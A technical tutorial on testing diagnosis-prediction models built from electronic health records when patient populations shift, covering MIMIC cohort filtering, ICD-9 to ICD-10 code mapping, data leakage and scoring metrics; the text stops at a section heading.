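# Testing diagnosis-prediction models from health records on shifted patient populations

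## Diagnosis prediction from hospital records, and what a shift in patients means

A diagnosis-prediction model uses the coded history in a patient's electronic health record (EHR) to estimate which diagnoses the patient will receive next. The EHR is the digital record that a hospital or practice keeps of diagnoses, procedures, drugs, tests and notes. Developers usually train such a model on one hospital's patients from one period, called the source. Hospitals then want to use it on a target, which is a group of people admitted some years later or somewhere else. A distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the patients, in their outcomes or in how staff record either. Models often perform worse after a shift, and the decline may not be visible in their output.

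### One patient, three admissions

Take an invented woman of 68. US hospitals describe each admission with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In the ninth version, with each code cut to its first three digits, her record looks like this:

| Admission | Codes | Diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250, 401 | diabetes, high blood pressure |
| 2 | 250, 401, 428 | diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure |
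| 3 | 250, 428, 584 | diabetes, heart failure, acute kidney failure |

The model reads the first two rows and predicts the third. Two of the three codes in the third row are repeats. High blood pressure no longer appears, but the condition rarely goes away, so almost certainly nobody coded it that time. The model therefore predicts what staff will record, which only partly overlaps with what the patient has.

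A multi-hot vector represents each admission with one entry per code in the dataset, 1 if the admission has that code and 0 if it doesn't. If the dataset had only five codes (250, 401, 428, 486 for pneumonia, and 584), her first two admissions would be [1,1,0,0,0] and [1,1,1,0,0], and the target would be [1,0,1,0,1]. A model might return [0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.12, 0.20].

In general, for a vocabulary of K codes, the history is x = (x₁, …, x_t) with each x_i in {0,1}^K, and the target y is the next admission's vector, x_{t+1}. The model maps x to K probabilities, where p̂_k estimates P(y_k = 1 | x). *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) defines next-visit diagnosis prediction in essentially this way. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ_k [y_k log p̂_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − p̂_k)], averaged over admissions and patients. In the example, the missed kidney failure adds 1.61 to this loss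 and the blood-pressure code that nobody wrote adds 1.90, so the loss penalises the model more for a gap in the record than for failing to predict organ failure.

A model's targets can be coarser than its inputs. *Dipole* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2017), for example, takes codes 250 (diabetes) and 254 (diseases of the thymus) as separate inputs but predicts one category that covers both. The choice of target codes strongly affects the score. *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank* (Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues, 2026) trained one architecture on British hospital records with two sets of codes. With 43 broad conditions, next-visit AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.841 and average precision was 0.375. With 9,217 ICD-10 codes, AUROC rose to 0.953 but average precision fell to 0.045. With so many codes, thousands are absent from any given visit, so a model can easily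 rank the present codes above most of the absent ones even when the top of its list is mostly wrong.

Predicting the onset of one disease is a different task, though the notation covers it as a special case with a single label. It makes sense to ask whether the invented woman will develop heart failure after her first admission, but not after her second, when the diagnosis is already in her record. When Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) predicted dementia and knee osteoarthritis in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, they therefore excluded every case whose history already held a code for the disease. They also excluded cases where the disease appeared within a year of the prediction, to keep out diagnoses already under way. Their model, built on 1.29 million patients of NYU Langone Health in New York, shows that much of an ordinary next-visit score comes from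 predicting codes already in the patient's record. When they gave repeated codes less weight in training, the model's overall precision and recall fell, but of the dementia and pancreatic cancer cases it caught at all, it caught a larger share by the time of the first recorded diagnosis.

### The main families of models

Recurrent networks read admissions in order and update a running summary at each one. In a long history, early admissions tend to fade from that summary, so later designs added attention, in which the network computes a weight for every past admission and predicts from the weighted sum. RETAIN runs two recurrent networks backwards from the latest visit. One produces a weight for each visit and the other weights the elements within it, so a user can trace a predicted probability back to individual codes. Its main test covered only heart failure. Dipole reads the sequence in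 both directions, compares three ways of computing the weights, and predicts the whole next visit.

Transformers compare all the codes in a history with one another at once. Li, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *BEHRT*, treated a diagnosis as a word, a visit as a sentence and a patient's history as a document, and added the patient's age at each visit. They masked 12% of the codes, swapped another 1.5% for random ones and trained the network to restore the originals, then tuned it to predict 301 conditions together. Their data came from nearly 1.6 million UK patients, who were already a selected group because each had at least five visits.

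Generative models extend a patient's history event by event, much as a language model extends a text. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M, which predicts the next diagnosis and when it will occur, for more than 1,000 diseases. Each disease enters the history only at first diagnosis, so the model gets no credit for predicting repeat diagnoses. They trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a volunteer research cohort, and tested it unchanged on 1.9 million Danes. A much larger model comes from the records vendor Epic, whose database holds more than 300 million patients. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) sample possible continuations of a patient's record and use them to estimate the chance of an outcome. They say that local calibration (whether predicted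 probabilities match what happens at a given site) and generalisation to new settings still need further validation.

Next-visit scores have improved less than one might expect over ten years of new architectures. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of true diagnoses that appeared among each model's 30 predictions. On two public datasets, this share was about 40% and 39% for RETAIN, and about 46% and 47% for the paper's own model, a language model trained to reason before it answers. Both models were tested on held-out patients from the same datasets, without any deliberate shift in population.

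### Who has tested them, and on what data

Few studies test their models on outside patients. The systematic review *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, 2025) found 84 studies published up to May 2023, of which 47 used recurrent networks and 22 used transformers. Next-visit diagnosis was the most common task, at 30 of 128 tasks. Only seven of the 84 studies tested whether the model generalised: four at another location, two on another period and three across demographic groups, with some studies counted more than once. In the review's table of studies, such tests look even rarer for diagnosis prediction. Neither of the two studies that tested on another period predicted the next visit's diagnoses. One predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease, and the other predicted death, long stays, readmission and intensive-care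 admission. The search predates the large generative models, so these counts are a little out of date.

Hama also rates 59 of the 84 studies at high risk of bias, mostly for how they handled rare outcomes, but acknowledges that the rating tool was not made for deep learning. A more telling result is that the precision of one model in the review fell by about half when the model had to predict diseases new to the patient.

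Three public databases of de-identified US records carry most of the work on shifts.

**MIMIC-III** covers intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, from 2001 to 2012. It was the most commonly used dataset in the review, with 31 of 125 uses. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for EHR models under shift, reports 46,520 patients, 58,977 encounters and 6,986 distinct ICD-9 codes. These totals imply that at least 73% of the patients have only one encounter, and therefore no next visit to predict. The rest were sick enough for intensive care and came back.

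**MIMIC-IV** comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-III, covers 2008 to 2019 in the versions most studies use, and includes other wards as well as intensive care. It contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 diagnosis codes because US hospitals switched systems in October 2015. It also overlaps with MIMIC-III, so a model trained on one and tested on the other can be tested on patients it was trained on. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026), which predicts bedside measurements rather than diagnoses, avoids this by using only MIMIC-III data from 2001 to 2008, when the hospital used an older charting system.

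**eICU** holds intensive-care stays from 208 US hospitals, which makes it the usual choice for comparing sites. Individual sites are small, though. *SMI* (2026) uses the ten hospitals with the most patients and has 24,179 people, about 2,400 per hospital. Researchers also use eICU to test models trained on Boston data, as *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) does for readmission to intensive care.

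### Three ways the patients can differ

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting a patient with history x and next diagnoses y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

A shift is any change in P(x, y) between source and target, and the factors give three places to look for it.

The mix of patients may change, which changes P(x). Avati and colleagues mention the rising share of women among patients of the US Veterans Affairs agency. If x includes sex, and a woman with a given history runs the same risks as before, then P(y | x) does not change, and a model that had learned it exactly would still give correct probabilities. Real models learn P(y | x) well where training patients are plentiful and extrapolate elsewhere, so a model trained mostly on men has to extrapolate for many women.

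A diagnosis can also become more or less common, which changes P(y). Suppose that in a bad flu winter the share of admissions with a pneumonia code rises from 10% to 20%, while the histories of pneumonia patients look the same as before, so P(x | y) is fixed. Bayes' rule then multiplies every patient's odds of pneumonia by (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. If the old model gives a patient a 30% risk, the true risk is now 49%. The order of patients from low to high risk stays the same, so a score that measures only ranking would not show that the old model now underestimates risk.

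The third possibility is that the same history now leads to different recorded diagnoses, a change in P(y | x). The clearest example is the 2015 switch of coding systems. Heart failure was coded as 428 in September and I50 in October, and a model trained on the old codes has no output for I50 unless it is altered. P(y | x) also changes when a hospital starts coding milder cases of acute kidney failure, but that change is harder to spot.

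*Deep Stable Representation Learning on Electronic Health Records* (Luo, Liu and Liu, 2022) gives a clinical example that could be a change in P(x) or in P(y | x), depending on what the record holds. Diabetes causes complications, and many diabetic patients take insulin, so a model may learn to treat insulin as the sign of risk. Some insurance does not cover insulin, and patients on those plans get other drugs or a diet instead. The model will then underestimate their risk. If x lists both diabetes and insulin, and only diabetes matters for complications, then P(x) has changed but P(y | x) has not, and the error comes from what the model learned. If the diabetes code is missing from the record, P(y | x) does change, because more of the patients without insulin now have diabetes.

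Real shifts nearly always combine the three kinds, partly because a change in patients' histories can also change how common a diagnosis is. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a history of heart failure, 60% of those get the code again at their next admission, and 5% of everyone else gets it for the first time. Heart failure then appears in 16% of next admissions. If the share with that history doubles to 40%, the figure rises to 27%, although no patient's risk has changed. A tester who sees only the rise from 16% to 27% cannot tell which kind of shift produced it.

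In next-visit prediction, this year's diagnoses become next year's history, so a new coding habit changes the labels y first and the inputs x soon after. The events that cause shifts also usually change several things at once. Avati and colleagues point out that COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, which treatments they got and how hospitals ran. Moving a model to another hospital changes both the population and the data format.

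### What a silent drop does to patients

When the patient population changes, a model still turns any row of ones and zeros into a full set of probabilities that look as plausible as before. The diagnosis codes that would reveal any errors arrive with the patient's next admission, which may be months later, or never arrive if the patient goes to a different hospital.

Suppose a ward in the flu winter example reviews every patient whose predicted risk of pneumonia is above 40%. The model predicts 30% for the patient whose actual risk is 49%, so the ward doesn't review that patient. If the hospital then retrains the model on that winter's data and keeps using it in spring, when the pneumonia rate is back to 10%, the model predicts 49% for a patient whose actual risk is 30%. Staff spend time on false alarms and may learn to disregard the true ones.

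Misplaced confidence makes both errors worse. Avati and colleagues warn of predictions on unfamiliar patients that are "wrong yet highly confident", and ask that a model's confidence fall wherever its accuracy does. In their tests of predicting death in hospital and length of stay, every learning method they tried generalised poorly overall. When a model predicts next-visit diagnoses, codes repeated from earlier visits can also hide how much worse it has become. A model that keeps listing the invented woman's diabetes and heart failure will get two of her three diagnoses right at almost any hospital, even if it has lost what little ability it had to predict her kidney failure.

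## Turning MIMIC records into a diagnosis-prediction test

MIMIC supplies tables of admissions and billing codes. A tester has to decide which patients to keep, what counts as a diagnosis, how to join two coding systems and where to split the training data from the test data. Any of these decisions can create a shift unrelated to the patients or hide a real difference between patient populations.

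### Which patients remain

The first filter drops patients with a single admission, who are most of the patients in MIMIC-III. Rodrigues-Jr, Brandoli and colleagues (2019), in *Patient trajectory prediction in the Mimic-III dataset, challenges and pitfalls*, counted 38,983 such patients out of 46,520. They also dropped admissions with no ICD codes or a negative duration, which left 7,483 patients with 19,911 admissions.

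Papers that use the same two-visit rule end up with different cohorts. Recent examples are *No Black Boxes* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025), *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *EviCare* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues require three visits.

| Work | Visits required | MIMIC-III patients | MIMIC-IV patients |
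| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | 2 | 7,493 | 85,155 |
| Rodrigues-Jr and colleagues | 2 | 7,483 | not used |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 | 6,497 | 49,558 (2013–2019 only) |
| Zhang and colleagues, *EviCare* | 2 | 5,449 | 79,393 |
| Luo and colleagues | 3 | 1,970 | 10,023 |

The smallest MIMIC-III cohort of patients with at least two visits is 27% smaller than the largest. A likely reason is that some pipelines also discard visits with no recorded procedures or no recorded drugs. Two papers can therefore describe their cohorts in the same words but report scores on noticeably different patients.

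Hu and colleagues' 6,497 patients are 14% of MIMIC-III, and Luo and colleagues' 1,970 are 4%. The missing patients include those who died during their first admission, those who recovered and stayed well, those who went to another hospital the next time, and those whose first admission came shortly before the data end. The remaining patients survived and were ill enough to return. A hospital running the model at discharge doesn't yet know who will return, so the test score covers only some of the patients who receive predictions. The score can also change when the return rate changes. If a new clinic kept milder heart-failure patients out of hospital, the returning patients would be sicker on average, and the score would change even if the model predicted each individual as well as before.

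This selection barely shows in the usual table of dataset statistics. Luo and colleagues' patients average 13.23 diagnosis codes per visit, and Hu and colleagues' average 13.06. But Luo and colleagues' patients have longer histories, averaging 3.69 visits against 2.66, which gives a model more old diagnoses to repeat.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV differ in the kinds of admissions they cover as well as in their years. *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index* (Baloch, Jha and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all MIMIC-III admissions include an intensive-care stay. The official description of the newer database, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), reports 94,458 intensive-care stays and 546,028 hospital admissions, so at most about 17% of admissions can include intensive care. This changes what "next visit" means. If a MIMIC-III patient spent a week on an ordinary ward between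 two spells of intensive care, that week usually has no row in the database, and the model has to predict the next critical illness. In MIMIC-IV, the next visit may be a routine stay. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of time should keep only admissions that include intensive care in both databases. The tester should also set a minimum age, because MIMIC-III includes newborns and MIMIC-IV has had none since version 2.0.

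### Full codes or groups

In the data used by Rodrigues-Jr and colleagues, the two-visit patients have 4,893 distinct ICD-9 codes between them, with about 13 on an average admission. Many studies reduce the number of codes with the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), a lookup table that assigns each ICD code to a broader category. CCS groups those 4,893 codes into 271 categories. The full scheme puts 426 tuberculosis codes into one category.

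Grouping raises scores partly because there are fewer labels to choose from. Ten labels picked at random would catch 0.2% of a patient's true diagnoses from a list of 4,893, and 3.7% from a list of 271. Near misses also count as correct. Suppose a model predicts 428.0 (unspecified congestive heart failure) and the record has 428.23 (acute on chronic systolic heart failure). With full codes, the model has made one false prediction and missed one true diagnosis, but with CCS its prediction is correct.

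Rodrigues-Jr and colleagues consider grouping codes unavoidable in MIMIC-III because 19,911 admissions are too few to train a network on 4,893 labels. That is a fair point about training, but in a test for shift, grouping can hide changes in coding. If a hospital's coders begin to specify the type of heart failure, and 428.23 replaces 428.0, the full-code score falls while the CCS score stays the same. A clinician who wants warning of heart failure can reasonably ignore the change, but someone who feeds predicted codes into another program can't. Scoring the same predictions both ways takes little extra work. If the full-code score drops much further than the grouped one, much of the drop probably comes from how staff choose codes within a category.

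Sorting diagnosis codes into very broad groups does not make labels stable. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) sorts MIMIC-III's codes into 20 groups and compares 2001–2008 with 2008–2012. The share of patients with a mental-disorder code rose from 24% to 42%. The share with a V code, which mostly records circumstances such as a past illness or a long-term treatment, rose from 36% to 63%. Both periods cover the same hospital and the same version of ICD. The patients may have changed somewhat, but more thorough coding seems a likelier explanation for much of such a large increase.

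### Joining ICD-9 to ICD-10

MIMIC-IV adds a second coding system, so its diagnoses are a mix of ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found 25,809 distinct diagnosis codes in their cohort, which includes both versions. Each code is a separate column in the model's input, so an old code has no connection to its successor unless the tester links them.

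Before October 2015, the record of a man whose type 2 diabetes has damaged his kidneys has the ICD-9 code 250.40, diabetes with renal manifestations. ICD-10 has at least three possible replacements: E11.21 for diabetic nephropathy, E11.22 for diabetic chronic kidney disease and E11.29 for other kidney complications. A tester who wants one set of labels can reconcile the two coding systems in several ways.

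- Convert 250.40 to all three new codes. One diagnosis becomes three labels, and probably only one of them is true.
- Convert it to a single code, say E11.21. The model then never sees E11.22 in its older training data and is bound to miss it in later patients.
- Convert the new codes back to 250.40. The labels now line up, at the price of a distinction that ICD-10 had added.

Converting ICD-10 codes back to ICD-9 is usually the safest choice for a test that spans the 2015 switch, but it also loses information. ICD-9 has a separate code, 250.42, for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications when the diabetes is uncontrolled. ICD-10 normally needs two codes, one for the kidney complication and E11.65 for high blood sugar. A table that converts codes one at a time turns the pair into 250.40 and some other diabetes code, and never produces 250.42.

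Cutting codes to their first three characters looks like a way round all this, but it isn't one.

| Label set | Before October 2015 | After | Same label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full code | 250.40 | E11.22 | no |
| First three characters | 250 | E11 | no |
| Shared disease category | diabetes with complications | diabetes with complications | yes |

The three-character categories in ICD-9 and ICD-10 also divide diabetes differently. ICD-9's 250 covers both main types, while ICD-10 puts type 1 under E10 and type 2 under E11. *ReLMem* (2026), which builds a next-visit test from MIMIC-IV, cuts codes to three characters (four for ICD-9 codes that begin with E) and then replaces each category with its official title. Matching by title would join 428 to I50, since both are called "Heart failure", but not 250 ("Diabetes mellitus") to E11 ("Type 2 diabetes mellitus").

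CCS labels need the same check. In *EviCare*, Zhang and colleagues report 285 CCS categories for MIMIC-III and 842 for MIMIC-IV. The ICD-9 table has only 285 categories, so most of the 842 must come from a separate grouping of ICD-10 codes. If nobody merged the two lists, heart failure still has one label before the switch to ICD-10 and a different one after it.

Some codes have no match. Najafi and colleagues linked codes to a disease ontology, shortening a code step by step when the exact one was missing. This still left 14,905 codes without a link, typically for symptoms and administrative matters, which they kept as separate inputs. Avati and colleagues, who predicted death and length of stay, converted Chinese ICD-10 codes to ICD-9 through a large medical thesaurus and accepted several matches per code. Baloch and colleagues, who scored severity against death, length of stay and intensive-care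 transfer, avoided conversion by using only ICD-10 admissions from MIMIC-IV. They also built their code list from the training patients alone and replaced any other code with an "unknown" marker.

An "unknown" marker works for inputs, but a diagnosis model has no output for a label that was absent from its training data. If 8% of the target's diagnoses fall outside the source's list, recall (the share of true diagnoses that the model predicts) cannot exceed 92%. Testers often delete such labels, so the score leaves out these errors. It is better to count them as misses and report the 8% separately. Filtering out rare codes can also hide errors. *Self-Attention Enhanced Patient Journey Understanding in Healthcare System* (2020) removes infrequent diagnoses with a threshold of five, which is reasonable within one dataset, but a code that is rare at the source may be common in the target.

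### Old diagnoses and new ones

Chronic diseases recur, as the invented woman's did, so a rule that only copies the last visit's diagnoses can score well on old diagnoses while predicting no new ones.

Zhang and colleagues' *EviCare* reports that an average visit has 12.08 CCS categories in MIMIC-III, 6.15 of them new to the patient, and 11.30 in MIMIC-IV, 4.82 of them new. Copying a patient's whole history could therefore catch about 49% of the diagnoses in MIMIC-III and 57% in MIMIC-IV. These estimates may be too low if the averages include first visits, where every diagnosis is new. *EviCare* also compares a range of models on MIMIC-III by precision among their top ten predictions, after training them on 5% of the usual data.

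| Model | All diagnoses (%) | New diagnoses only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, a general language model given the history as text | 47.0 | 2.8 |
| BoxLM, which uses the hierarchy of codes | 45.4 | 16.5 |
| RETAIN | 38.7 | 16.4 |
| StageNet, a recurrent network | 35.7 | 20.4 |
| EviCare, which combines Qwen3 with BoxLM | 51.7 | 24.4 |

The ranking of the first four models nearly reverses between all diagnoses and new ones. Qwen3 leads on all diagnoses but is almost useless on new ones, while StageNet is last on all diagnoses and best on new ones. With so little training data, the trained networks are at a disadvantage against a ready-made language model. More data might close the gap on all diagnoses, but it would not improve Qwen3's 2.8% on new ones. The comparison does not include a rule that simply copies the last visit, though Qwen3 behaves rather like one. It predicted a clotting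 disorder because the patient had had one before, although the condition is usually short-lived. Any new test should include the copying rule, which takes a few lines of code and shows how much of a model's score could be achieved by copying alone.

Published figures for new diagnoses are not all comparable, because papers define "new" in two ways. *Context-aware Health Event Prediction via Transition Functions on Dynamic Disease Graphs* (2021) calls a disease emerging if it was absent from the previous visit. *EviCare* requires it to be absent from the whole history. If the invented woman's high blood pressure is left out of the record at her third admission and coded again at her fourth, it is new only by the first definition. The stricter definition is better for judging whether a model can foresee illness, because the looser one rewards it for guessing when coders will record an old disease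 again after omitting it.

The denominators differ as well. Let y be the set of true diagnoses, split into y_old and y_new, and let T be the model's top k predictions. Recall then splits into two parts:

|T ∩ y| / |y| = |T ∩ y_old| / |y| + |T ∩ y_new| / |y|

The 2021 paper reports the two terms on the right, which add up to the ordinary score. The second term is small whenever a patient has few new diagnoses, however good the model is. Dividing by |y_new| instead gives the share of new diagnoses that the model finds. In that paper, emerging diseases made up more of the total recall as k, the number of predictions, increased, so repeat diagnoses account for more of a top-10 score than of a top-40 score.

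Separate scores for repeat and new diagnoses are nearly essential when testing under shift. Suppose that half the diagnoses in the source population are repeats, and a model finds 60% of the repeats and 15% of the new ones. Its overall recall is 37.5%. In the target population, patients have longer histories, and 60% of diagnoses are repeats. The model still finds 60% of the repeats but only 5% of the new ones. Its recall on new diagnoses has fallen by two thirds, yet its overall recall has risen to 38%.

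Unless the tester links ICD-9 codes to their ICD-10 equivalents, every chronic disease looks new at a patient's first admission after the October 2015 code change. The same happens if the tester drops ICD-9 admissions, because a diagnosis from 2013, for example, is then missing from the patient's history. The tester therefore has to convert the codes before dividing diagnoses into old and new.

### Patients on one side, dates in three-year groups

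All of a patient's admissions should be in the same data split. Otherwise, the model can train on a patient's first two admissions and be tested on a later one with the same chronic diseases. Zhang and colleagues, who built the reasoning model described earlier, follow the common practice of dividing patients 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets.

Patients with many visits can still dominate the test. One person in *EviCare*'s MIMIC-IV data has 169 visits, which could supply 168 test cases. *ReLMem* allows several examples per patient in training but only one in the test. Han and colleagues always predict the last recorded visit, which also gives each patient one test case but favours long histories. Published split sizes are also worth adding up. Han and colleagues list 6,000, 1,900 and 1,000 patients for a MIMIC-III cohort of 7,493, but the three splits total 8,900, so at least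 one of these figures is wrong.

The overlap between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV is harder to deal with. The shared admissions, from 2008 to 2012, have different patient numbers in each database, and nobody outside the project can match them. Hu and colleagues keep only admissions from 2013–2019 in MIMIC-IV, and *Structure-aware Hypergraph Transformer for Diagnosis Prediction in Electronic Health Records* (2025) keeps those from 2013–2022. This removes the shared admissions, but a patient admitted in 2006 and again in 2015 is still in both databases. The remaining overlap matters when a model trained on one database is tested directly on the other, but not when each database has its own training and test sets, as in Hu and colleagues' main experiments.

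*MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022) is the official remedy for patients appearing in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. It keeps the MIMIC-III stays from 2001 to 2008, when the intensive-care units used the CareVue record system, and leaves out 6,636 people who also appear in MIMIC-IV. Its makers warn that the remaining group is biased towards patients who died, because those removed had survived to be admitted again. This bias is a particular problem for next-visit prediction, which needs patients who return. The makers checked the subset against version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV, but version 3.0 added admissions from 2020 to 2022, so a patient from 2006 who first came back in 2021 may be in both datasets.

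Using only MIMIC-IV is simpler because its patient IDs are consistent, but its dates need some decoding. The database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100–2200. The intervals between one patient's admissions stay correct, but the same shifted year corresponds to different real years for different patients. MIMIC-IV therefore gives each patient one shifted year, called the anchor year, and a three-year group that contains the corresponding real year: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016, 2017–2019 or 2020–2022.

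Suppose a patient's anchor year is 2158 and the anchor year group is 2011–2013. An admission in shifted year 2162 came four years later, so it took place between 2015 and 2017. In general, an admission in shifted year s, for a patient with anchor year a and a group that starts in year g, falls between g + (s − a) and g + 2 + (s − a). Applying the group to all of a patient's admissions without this correction would wrongly date the 2162 admission to 2011–2013, before the switch to ICD-10. The code version also helps date admissions, since an ICD-10 code means the discharge came after the switch.

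A cut at a single calendar year therefore can't be exact. A limit of 2013 falls in the middle of a group, and Hu and colleagues' target of patients admitted "after 2017" is similarly imprecise. A careful tester puts an admission in the early period only if its latest possible year is before the cut, puts it in the late period only if its earliest possible year is after the cut, and drops the rest. Neither MIMIC-III nor MIMIC-IV can show how a model performs in a particular flu winter, because MIMIC-III's dates preserve the season but hide the year, while MIMIC-IV's preserve only the approximate year.

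### What the model may know, and when

MIMIC's diagnosis table comes from hospital billing, and its codes have no dates or times of their own. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours, leaves the codes out because staff typically assign them at discharge, so nobody can show that they existed at hour 48. Including a billing code such as "cardiac arrest" could give the model a good deal of information about how the stay went.

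Next-visit prediction largely avoids this problem by using only completed admissions. *CPLLM* (2023) predicted diagnoses for the next admission in MIMIC-IV, rather than the next single diagnosis, because the order of diagnoses within a stay may be unknown. The safe rule is to withhold everything from the target visit, as *ReLMem* does. Leaks tend to come from extra inputs that look harmless. In a second audit, the study of intensive-care deaths found that its earlier version had given the model the total length of the stay, which is known only at discharge and is associated with a higher risk of death. The study removed this input and replaced all its earlier results. Rodrigues-Jr and colleagues found that including the type and duration of admissions slightly improved recall in next-visit prediction, but a fair test can include duration only for past admissions.

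Joining tables carelessly can distort a test more than any single leaked variable. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) audited a public dataset that links chest X-rays to eight diagnosis labels from MIMIC-IV. It found that 36.0% of the images had labels from their own admission, 31.9% from an earlier one and 32.0% from a later one, apparently because the dataset's makers had copied one record per patient to all of that patient's images. Depending on the disease, 13% to 56% of the positive labels were negative in the image's own admission. The labels also came from keyword searches, which matched codes for family history, screening and vaccination. Joining on the admission number and selecting diagnoses by code prevents both mistakes.

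Even correctly joined labels come from billing records, which can omit diagnoses. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) used a text-reading program to extract diagnoses from MIMIC-III discharge summaries and compared them with the assigned codes. The comparison suggested that some frequent codes were missing in up to 35% of cases, especially for conditions unlikely to be the main reason for intensive care. The program also makes errors, so 35% is a rough figure.

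The position of a code on the bill also matters. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) defines heart failure in MIMIC as code 428 or I50 in first or second place. Accepting only first place is more reliable but misses most patients. The paper cites a Mayo Clinic study in which only 10% of the heart-failure cases that reviewers found by hand had code 428 first. If the source and target use different position rules, their measured rates of heart failure will differ even if their patients are alike.

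### Checklist

- Report the number of patients after each filter, and the share of admissions with intensive care on both sides.
- Score full codes and groups, and check that each group covers both versions of ICD.
- Fix the code list on source patients only. Count target diagnoses outside it as misses.
- Convert codes before deciding which diagnoses are new, and define "new" against the whole history.
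- Give separate scores for old and new diagnoses, next to a rule that copies the last visit.
- Keep each patient on one side. Across MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, use the CareVue subset and check which version of MIMIC-IV it was screened against.
- Work out the possible years of each MIMIC-IV admission, and drop those that straddle the cut.
- Write down the moment of prediction, and remove every input that staff could not have had by then.

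## Measuring how much performance a shift costs

After settling the patients, codes and dates, a tester chooses a score. Several common scores rise or fall just because diagnoses become more or less frequent, so a tester can mistake a change in the patients for a change in how well the model works. Any score also needs something to compare it with to show how much a shift lowers performance.

### Scoring one patient's list

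At her third admission, the invented woman had codes 250, 428 and 584. The model's predictions, ranked by probability, were 250 (0.92), 401 (0.85), 428 (0.70), 584 (0.20) and 486 (0.12).

Recall@k is the share of a visit's true diagnoses (y) that appear among the model's top k codes (T), or |T ∩ y| / |y|. The model's top three codes for her include two of her three diagnoses, so recall@3 is 67%. Recall@k can't reach 100% when a visit has more than k diagnoses. On a MIMIC-III visit with 13 codes, for example, recall@10 can't exceed 10/13, or 77%. Luo and colleagues avoid this limit by dividing by the smaller of k and |y|, and call the result accuracy@k. If a model gets four of those 13 codes into its top ten, its recall@10 is 31% and its accuracy@10 is 40%, so it helps to check which measure is behind a paper's "top-10" score.

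NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on where in the list the correct codes are. A correct code in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. The total is then divided by what a perfect list would earn:

NDCG@k = [Σ_{i ≤ k} r_i / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ_{i ≤ min(k, |y|)} 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

Here r_i is 1 if the code in position i is correct and 0 if it isn't. The woman's list has correct codes in positions 1 and 3, so it scores 1.5. A perfect list would score 2.13, so NDCG@3 is 0.70. If the model swapped 401 and 428, recall@3 would stay at 67% but NDCG@3 would rise to 0.77.

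Recall@k, accuracy@k and NDCG@k all depend on how many diagnosis codes staff record. Beyond k diagnoses, each extra one lowers the highest possible recall@k but makes it easier to score well on accuracy@k and NDCG@k, because more of the possible guesses are right.

### Scoring one diagnosis across patients

For a single diagnosis, a tester can set a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the diagnosis who are flagged, specificity is the share of patients without it who are not flagged, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the diagnosis. F1 combines precision and sensitivity as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of missed cases. Weighted F1 averages F1 over all diagnosis codes, weighting each code by its number of true cases. It therefore mostly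 reflects common codes, many of them for chronic diseases that are recorded again at each visit.

AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who gets the diagnosis above a random patient who doesn't, so it needs no threshold. With thousands of codes, a tester can either average the AUROCs of the separate codes or pool every pair of patient and code into one calculation. A pooled AUROC can be high even if the model barely tells patients apart, because it also rises when the model scores common diagnoses, such as high blood pressure, above rare ones, such as disease of the thymus.

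AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity as the threshold varies, and average precision is a common way to compute it. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 for any diagnosis, but its AUPRC equals the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.05 may be good for a very rare disease.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares probabilities with what happened. The tester sorts predictions into bins, for example 0–10% and 10–20%, and computes

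ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |o_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, p_b is the average prediction and o_b is the observed frequency. If 1,000 patients each get a prediction of 10% and 200 of them turn out to have the diagnosis, ECE is 0.10. Pooled over a full code list, ECE is close to useless. With 13 codes present out of 4,500, a model that predicts zero for everything has an ECE of 0.003. A tester should compute it separately for each diagnosis that someone will act on.

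### What prevalence does by itself

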